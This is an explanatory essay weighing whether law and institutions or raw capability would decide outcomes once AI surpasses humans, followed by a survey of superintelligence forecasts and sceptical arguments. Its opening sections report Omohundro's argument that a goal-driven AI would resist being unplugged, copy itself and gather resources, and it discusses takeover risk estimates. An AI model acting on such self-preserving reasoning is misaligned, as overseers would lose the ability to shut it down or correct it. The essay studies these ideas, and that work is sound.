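# Whether governance or technical capability decides outcomes once AI surpasses humans

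## The question and its terms

Superintelligence is the usual name for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether it is near, distant or even possible. They also disagree about what would determine the outcome for people if it arrived. The systems' abilities might determine it regardless of legislation, or it might depend on governance, meaning the laws, standards, contracts, company commitments and treaties that apply to AI, and the bodies that enforce them.

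### The chess engine and its off switch

Chess programs illustrate the dispute. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes how the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, a top grandmaster, in November 2020 after starting two pawns down. The strongest engines now beat every human, but any owner can still close the program in the middle of a game, and the program cannot prevent this.

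Playing better chess would not change this, because chess moves cannot affect the power supply. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who opened a paper on the "basic drives" of AI with a chess-playing robot, argued that it would change if the robot's goal concerned games won in the world and the robot could predict the effects of its actions. In explaining his reasoning in a talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal. An unplugged robot plays no more chess, so preventing the unplugging scores better than allowing it. Making copies on other machines and acquiring extra resources also score well, even if nobody has programmed the robot to want to survive.

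A post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), rejects this. Programmers define a chess program's goal relative to a search space, the set of moves it considers, and the goal has no meaning outside that space. A designer could widen the space to include actions in the world, but then the danger comes from the designer's choice. The post gives the example of teaching chess to an armed drone, where the designer should expect that the drone could kill its opponent.

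Both sides think the danger depends on which actions the system can take, so they are closer than they sound. The Utrecht objection is right about chess programs but much less reassuring about AI agents, which developers deliberately equip to run code and use other software. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, expects the range of actions to keep growing, because personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better with more freedom to act, and the market rewards that.

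An owner can also lose the ability to turn a machine off even if the machine does not resist. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed out that people who cannot keep up with a fast machine may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. Nielsen worries about dependence. He doubts that anyone could now "turn off" Facebook or X, even if the platforms did society more harm than good, because so many powerful interests depend on them.

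The owner of an AI system keeps control as long as the system cannot reach its off switch, no copies run elsewhere, somebody notices trouble in time, and switching it off would do less harm than leaving it running. Skill at programming, persuasion or business could affect all of these conditions, unlike skill at chess.

### From intelligence to outcome

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they complain that "intelligence" is too slippery a word to reason with, and they split it into capability and power. That split gives a chain from intelligence to capability to power to outcome.

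Capability is what a system can do when it tries, measured by the tasks it completes. Power is the ability to change what happens in the world, which also requires access, resources and the compliance of others. A model that can write a working cyberattack but has no network connection is capable but has very little power. A mediocre official with the authority to sign contracts has more power than capability. How a powerful system's actions affect people depends a good deal on alignment, the degree to which the system's goals match theirs.

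Rules can address the developer, the system, or the institutions around both. Rules for developers apply earliest. A regulator might limit training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or require safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of measured ability. One measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. These rules fail if the measurement comes too late, or if a developer outside the regulator's reach builds the system anyway.

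Once an AI system is running, rules can restrict what it may do. Enforcing them depends on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why from its visible reasoning and actions. It also depends on sanctions, which are losses imposed on a system or its developer for breaking a rule. Sanctions can deter developers because companies dislike fines. It is far less clear whether a loss would deter an AI system, because that depends on the system's goals.

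The remaining rules bind banks, hospitals, courts, armies and cloud providers. They govern which accounts an AI system may open, which decisions it may sign and which machines it may control, so they limit how much power it can gain from its capability. Their weak point is competition, because an institution that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't.

### Three senses of "surpass"

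People use "surpass" for three quite different comparisons, and a lot of argument about superintelligence slides between them.

A system can be better than people at one task. AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind revealed in 2017, learned chess without any human games and decisively beat the leading engine after less than 24 hours of training. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* judges that it could defeat all of humanity combined at chess, though nobody has tested this. Even complete superiority at chess gives a system no power outside the game. A chess engine can also have gaps within the game. Stockfish, for example, rates some blocked positions as winning when a person can see at once that they are draws.

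A superintelligent system is one that is better than humans at nearly all tasks, where the comparison is usually with individuals or experts. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) also considered the quantity of work, describing systems that outperform experts in most fields and do as much work as a giant company. That is an enormous amount of work, but the world has many large corporations, as well as governments and armies.

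A system, or a group of systems, can also be stronger than humanity acting together, with its factories, courts, weapons and own AI tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that biology does not fix human ability, since people keep gaining from what they build, including AI. As a small example, Stafford says in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the level of human chess rose once anyone could play against an engine.

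A definition of superintelligence can build in the step from "better at nearly all tasks" to "stronger than everyone together" without an argument for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones (*The Problem* (2024) is the fullest short account of MIRI's position). By this definition, a superintelligent system already has most of the power. If the definition covers only cognitive tasks, one still has to show why surpassing humans at those tasks would lead to such power.

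### How the question arose

When Wiener wrote, machines played chess at an amateur level, and checkers programs that learned from past games could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He took this as evidence against the belief that a machine must stay subject to its maker. He worried that machines would act so fast that human criticism might arrive long after it could have made a difference. He also worried that a machine's purpose might not match what people wanted, and imagined one trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival because its rules for victory did not reflect what the country wanted. He thought people were contradicting themselves in asking for a slave that was both intelligent and subservient.

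Five years later the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway growth. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, a condition that most later work on AI safety addresses.

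The economist Robin Hanson thought his colleagues should worry less about robots' values and more about the law robots would live under. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), he compared the problem to choosing a foreign country to live in. People would look for good prices and safety from theft and violence, and few would choose a country because its inhabitants were weak or gave the right answers to a survey of values. He applied this first to robots of roughly human ability, with whom people could trade, and then to vastly more capable robots. By then, people would be like retirees abroad, with little to sell and some savings to protect. He argued that they could still live well if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves.

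One reader replied that such a law must include effective ways to prevent any party from centralising power. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects instead that an AI which wanted people to have what they want would be worth far more to them than any trading partner. That seems right, but the appeal of Hanson's proposal was that nobody would have to get the AI's values right, and relying on such an AI gives that up.

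Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide audience. Bostrom distinguished methods that limit what a system can do from methods that shape its goals, and asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a large enough advantage to dominate the world.

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, writing for OpenAI, a leading developer, put forward three ideas for managing superintelligence. First, the leading efforts would coordinate, perhaps by joining one government-backed project or by agreeing to cap the yearly growth in frontier capability. Second, an international authority modelled on the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, would inspect, audit and restrict any effort above a threshold of capability or computing resources. Companies would adopt parts of this scheme voluntarily at first, and work below the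 threshold would stay free of licences and audits. Third, researchers would have to find a technical way to make superintelligence safe, which OpenAI described as an open problem.

OpenAI also argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. That argument is in tension with its proposal, because a worldwide cap on the growth of capability would need much of the same surveillance. OpenAI hoped that tracking computing power and energy use could provide much of what was needed.

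### Three positions

MIRI makes the strongest case that capability decides outcomes. It argues that nothing halts AI progress at the human level, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding processors is easier than enlarging a human brain. It also argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that current methods would very probably give it the wrong ones. Omohundro adds that a capable system will treat any barrier to its goal as a problem to solve, and a law would be one such barrier. MIRI still holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe, so in its view rules can decide whether anyone builds a superintelligence, but very little after that.

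MIRI's most vivid evidence that AI could suddenly surpass humans comes from Go. Within a year, programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games, and Wiener had already noted that a machine could train for push-button war only on simulations. It is an open question how far the Go result applies to gaining power in the world.

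Narayanan and Kapoor give the best modern case that governance decides outcomes. They argue that AI does good and harm when people deploy it, and that many steps separate a better model from any effect on society. Firms must build products, users must learn them, and organisations and laws must adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of the delay in replacing it. They also argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them even by improving its own design.

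However, they regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, as incoherent, and they decline to predict what comes after the advanced AI they describe. Their argument is therefore least developed for machines that far surpass humans, which is the hardest case. They also write that the limits "are (and should be)" external to the systems, and the "should be" matters because somebody has to keep the limits there. Hanson does accept vastly superior machines, and he answers that they would need law for their dealings with each other.

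The remaining position is that rules determine outcomes only while people keep leverage over AI systems, meaning that they can withhold something from those systems or penalize them. Nielsen comes close to this view. He accepts that institutions, norms and laws could control superintelligent systems as they control other powerful actors, but only if those mechanisms keep pace with the systems' capabilities. A handicap in chess is roughly equivalent to leverage. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that luck or a small asymmetry often lets an ordinary person beat a far superior machine. A two-pawn handicap was not enough for Nakamura to beat a chess engine, but a large enough one would have been. The political question is how much leverage people have and how fast they are giving it away.

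They could give it away in more than one way. A handover is a deliberate transfer of major decisions from people to AI systems. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as institutions stop needing human work and judgement, without any takeover. Coexistence, the hoped-for alternative, is a lasting state in which people and more capable AI both persist and people keep a tolerable share of resources and decisions. This position is the easiest of the three to defend, partly because it claims so little. It becomes informative only when someone specifies which form of leverage matters and at what level of AI capability that leverage runs out. It also has to allow for a well-aligned system, which might respect human interests even when nobody could force it to.

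AI systems in late 2026 can write and run code, search the web and operate other software on a user's behalf. What they can reach depends on the permissions people give them and on how well the surrounding security works, whereas a chess engine cannot reach its own off switch because its moves are confined to the board.

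## Whether superintelligence is near, distant or unattainable

Writing a law takes years, and building a body to enforce it takes longer, so the arrival date of superintelligence limits which rules can be in place by then. Forecasts of that date differ widely. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. An expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled that spring gave a median of 2050 for a less capable kind of system. Some researchers argue that machines will never reach superintelligence.

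### What a time horizon measures

Many of the near-term forecasts start from measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

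p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the t at which (t/h)^β equals one quarter.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58, and the same curve would put the 95% horizon at around two minutes. The two-minute figure is only indicative, because METR does not publish horizons at such high success rates, which would take many more tasks to measure. But it gives some idea of why the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*,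 calls 50% a low bar and complains that the famous version of the chart ignores reliability.

The 50% is an average across tasks, and success rates on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons at the 50% level have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, about 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR used to report that horizons doubled every seven months. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days for the same period on the old set. Some of that change came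 from remeasuring the same models, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Counting only from 2024, the doubling time was 89 days.

METR's tasks then became too easy to measure the newest models precisely. A precise estimate of a model's time horizon requires some tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest METR had. The confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR estimated a horizon of around 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

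### From a trend to a date

If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, it needs seven more doublings to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. It would get there around the end of 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, in autumn 2028 at 131 days, and in 2030 at the older rate of one every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) makes up a sizable part of spending on computing power. It still suggests a median of about three years to human-level AI.

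Turning a horizon into a date for superintelligence takes a further step, which is weak because nobody knows what horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, originally used time horizons to estimate when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree about whether the trend should bend upwards.

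The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. It subtracts one from the uplift, so that no speed-up counts as zero, estimates how quickly the result doubles, and extends that growth until the uplift matches what an automated coder would provide. Uplift is closer to what the group wants to forecast, but an engineer's true speed-up is hard to measure.

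The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By 10 November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the group's forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. With such a system, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

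They changed their minds because METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance. METR thought that anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

### Christiano's estimates

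In an interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "maybe" a third if development does not slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gives these forecasts in a personal capacity.

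In his Toronto lectures the same month, Christiano said there was no quantitative model for these estimates and that any figure expresses someone's subjective opinion. He projects the progress since 2018 forward another four years, which he says could give the world billions of systems that outperform the best people at everything (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He sees no evidence of a slowdown within that period. He considers one year possible because automated AI research could shorten that period.

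He also said in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) that AI systems now do acceptable work on about 40% of the jobs in a freelance benchmark, up from less than 2% a year earlier. The jobs take a person around ten hours. He described October's AI advances in mathematics as greater than those of the previous decade.

Paul Christiano's estimates have risen quickly. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. Over two months his probability of sustained acceleration rose from 50% to about two-thirds. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 for an AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star. That milestone is stranger and harder, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the upward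 direction is clear enough.

If superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, that would not refute Christiano, who thinks its arrival within the year is less likely than not. It would be much stronger evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would find it "surprising to me but not shocking" if nothing close existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call from Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown. If they act on it, a missed date would be weak evidence about whether the forecasters were right.

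### Whether the trend holds outside the test

METR cautions that its tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained, have clear success criteria and need little background knowledge. It also notes that the times it records for humans are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when the work is judged as a whole by people rather than by automatic tests. However, METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, starting from very different levels.

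Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample for METR's benchmark is small and biased, and that the tasks leave out other agents, scarce resources and mistakes with serious consequences. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

The writer Ramez Naam has better evidence for a similar worry, because he uses records of work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he puts the 80% horizon on real internal tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap was expected, since METR had estimated that an expert on a project could be as much as ten times faster than METR's own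 paid testers.

A 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, or less than two years at 131 days each, so it weakens the near-term forecasts less than its size suggests. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the gap will never close, which would be a more serious problem for the forecasts. Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may give harder jobs to better models, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the real-task horizon is the measurement to watch. If horizons on real research work stay at minutes while benchmark horizons stretch to months, the benchmark trend never measured the ability that the forecasts depend on.

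### The forecasts that put it decades away

The later dates come mostly from surveys. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047.

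The experts' 50% chance by 2050 was conditional, but people usually quote it without the condition. Multiplying it by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional median would fall later. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. A system that just met the definition might fall well short of superintelligence. The panel was therefore estimating the date of an easier event than Christiano was, but still gave a later year.

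*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), from the AI Impacts project, is the largest survey of researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, and others gave the probability after fixed numbers of years. Katja Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, provided that science continued without major disruption.

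But Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the answer was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for every task. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Perhaps respondents pictured different work for each question, such as surgery for occupations and spreadsheets for tasks. Whatever the reason, respondents with a settled view of the future would not have answered this way.

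Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, avoids vague definitions by listing specific tests. In July 2026, its forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. That level is tested with a form of the Turing test, a reading test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass a harder Turing test, do well on exams and programming tests, and assemble a model car. An AI that excelled at research but lacked competent robot hands would therefore not qualify.

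Expert polls on when superintelligence will arrive are hard to refute. Respondents don't have to state a model, so nobody can point to a faulty premise. If superintelligence arrived before the median date, that wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because the experts gave some probability to earlier dates. Their shorter-range predictions are a better test of their accuracy.

### How much of the gap is definition

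The table also includes a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). It also includes Patel's interview with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1/3 within a year of November 2026 | Development does not slow |
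| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that could replace all of a company's human ones | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, in debate with Erdil | Intelligence explosion that yields AI beyond any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Companies do not substantially slow down |
| Erdil, in the same debate | The same | 10–20% within three years | None stated |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
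| Greenblatt | AI that beats all humans on the job | Median around 2033 | None stated |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system", including robotics | October 2032 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beyond 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science |
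| Grace and colleagues | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | Median 2116 | No major disruption to science |

Much of the variation in forecasts comes from definitions. The Metaculus community's forecasts for two kinds of "general" AI are about four years apart, and one group of researchers gave forecasts 69 years apart for two wordings of the question. Definitions of superintelligence vary just as much. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* uses one sense of the word to mean an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it had its own labs and factories, and forecasts the gap between AGI and that point separately.

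But Kokotajlo and Erdil answered much the same question and still gave "over 50%" and "10–20%" respectively. Erdil traces the difference to one disagreement, over whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research for long on a fixed supply of chips and data. He thinks the evidence that it can is thin. The difference matters less to a legislature than it might seem, because a 10–20% chance within three years is still a large risk to leave without rules, and the two men agreed that society needs a plan in either case.

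### How earlier forecasts turned out

The oldest forecasts were far too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good, in the paper that introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, thought that one would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promised in six months happened in six to 18. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a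 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

Even forecasts based on this year's trends have quickly become outdated. Using data up to April 2026, one team estimated that the longest tasks models can do without any written reasoning would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the limit is probably already 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The paper also cautions that Astra nearly exhausts the tasks used for the estimate.

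The AI Futures Project's record is more mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits Kokotajlo with an impressively accurate 2021 forecast of the following years, though the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, depicted superintelligence arriving by early 2028. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that 2027 was close to the team's single most likely year for the takeoff, rather than a median, and that some members' medians were later. By January 2026 the team had moved its superintelligence date to 2034, as Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* reported. Now it expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Because the team's forecast has changed this much within two years, the latest version deserves less confidence than the team's track record alone would suggest.

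It seems right to lean earlier than the 2050 median, especially as the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't establish that 2027 is right, because experts can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be correct that replacing every professional takes decades.

### The proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

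Some critics, including one writing in ITWeb, doubt claims of superintelligence because nobody has settled what intelligence means. Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) go further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to show mathematically that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data within any realistic amount of time.

They first describe human behaviour as pairs of situations and behaviours. A situation s is a string of n symbols, and B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, out of all possible behaviours B. This definition is broad, since almost anything can be written as a string. A long enough string could even cover a person's whole past, which one could argue is part of their situation.

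Next they imagine an engineer with perfect, noise-free examples drawn from a distribution D of human behaviour, and any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as situations get longer. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than chance. This weak requirement makes the result stronger, because if even this is infeasible, so is anything better.

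"Infeasible" is used here as in complexity theory, where a method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The proof also assumes that no efficient randomised method solves every problem in the class NP. Nobody has proved this, but almost all computer scientists believe it.

The final step connects learning to a problem already known to be hard under that assumption. You are given a source of examples and promised that either a short program fits them perfectly or no program of the permitted length does better than chance, and you have to say which. If the engineer had an efficient learning method, you could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. The program would beat chance exactly when there was a pattern, so this would solve the hard problem efficiently. Therefore, no such learning method exists.

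Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), identifies a gap in this last step. The problem used in the proof is hard because its examples may come from any distribution, including ones whose patterns are as well hidden as those in a good cipher. The engineer only needs to learn from the kind of distribution that people produce. To complete the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases, but they assume this without justification.

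Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to a repair. It would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has, and it would have to account for the built-in biases of real learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others. A defender could answer that we can't count on the structure of human behaviour being helpful, because we don't know what it is. That is true, but it doesn't prove that the structure is unhelpful.

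An earlier proof gives good reason for caution about such results. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that training even a three-node neural network is NP-complete, which makes it intractable in the worst case if P ≠ NP. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters because the data they use aren't the worst case.

Even a repaired proof would apply only to *human-like* behaviour, whereas a superintelligence would need to outperform people, as AlphaZero does at chess, without having to resemble them. No benchmark result would refute the theorem, because van Rooij and colleagues can regard an impressive system as a mere imitation of human cognition. Guerzhoy's objection does weaken the argument, because it shows that the theorem, though true, concerns a harder problem than the one AI companies face.

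### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system in their surroundings. Such a system keeps changing its own parts and how they interact. Its behaviour depends on its history and has no fixed range, so past samples don't represent the future. Mathematical models, including the statistical ones that AI systems learn, work only where samples do represent the future. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that, because computers can run only mathematical models, no computer can have human-level general intelligence.

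Much of this is plausible as an account of why nobody can predict a particular person's life. The step from modelling to performance is weaker, because an engineer can build something that does a task without reproducing the system that already does it. Aeroplanes, for example, fly without a model of a bird's muscles. A model can also be useful even if it is accurate only for a short time. Weather forecasts work for several days, although the atmosphere is a complex system too. And an AI system can take in new information and correct itself as it goes, which is how people cope with a world that nobody can model fully.

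Unlike van Rooij and colleagues, Landgrebe and Smith make claims that experience can test. They argue that machines will not master human language or social interaction. Current chatbots make the claim about language hard to maintain unless "master" means something very demanding. The claim about social interaction is more open. An AI that ran a company or a long negotiation better than experienced people, in unfamiliar conditions, would be strong evidence against their view.

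Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is often listed with the same sceptics, but his claim is much narrower. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence and is working on systems that would learn to predict how the physical world responds to actions. If he is right, companies may be spending money on the wrong design, and forecasts based on current trends are too early. He doesn't claim that machines cannot surpass people, and a breakthrough in his preferred approach could bring superintelligence closer. At the other extreme, MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if smarter-than-human AI were still two decades away.

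It is getting harder to say what would prove LeCun wrong, because today's leading systems combine a language model with trial-and-error training, code execution and other software. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to these additions and counts it as support for his view that language models are not enough. If such a system reached superintelligence, the two sides could easily disagree about whether a language model had done it.

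### What the 2026 benchmarks settle

Two benchmarks provide the strongest evidence against the sceptics. The first, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent into small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal itself. Humans can solve all of them. At its release in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% with extra software that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory.

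The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Between the two scores, the research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected it and cut it from 50 problems to 43. The scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, but corrections can't explain a rise of that size. In late November, Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and had written the proof in a language that computers can check. If mathematicians confirm that the formal statement matches the problem, the proof will matter far more than any benchmark score.

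These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat patterns from its training data, and against predictions that unfamiliar puzzles or advanced mathematics would remain beyond it for decades. They also count somewhat against LeCun's view, though less strongly, because the best systems rely on so much surrounding software. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that games and proofs have fixed rules, and that they expect computers to do well in such areas. The results fit the near-term forecasts, but a test on which scores rise from almost nothing to nearly full marks in months can't measure how much further the models have to go.

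Both benchmarks also differ from most work in the same ways as METR's tasks. Somebody has already chosen the problem, a computer can check the answer, and a failed attempt has few consequences. A scientist has to decide which question is worth a year of work, and a minister may not learn for a decade whether a policy worked. Superintelligence, as most people use the word, would also have to be better than humans at this kind of work.

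AI research itself may fall somewhere in between. METR had six models try to improve an already highly optimised program for training a small language model, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and human contributors were cheaper at larger budgets, even though most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. Those models came before Astra, so the comparison may already be out of date.

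## How fast AI could speed up its own development and how fast rules can follow

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and the research yields better AI. But gains also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. AI progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and slows down if the second is.

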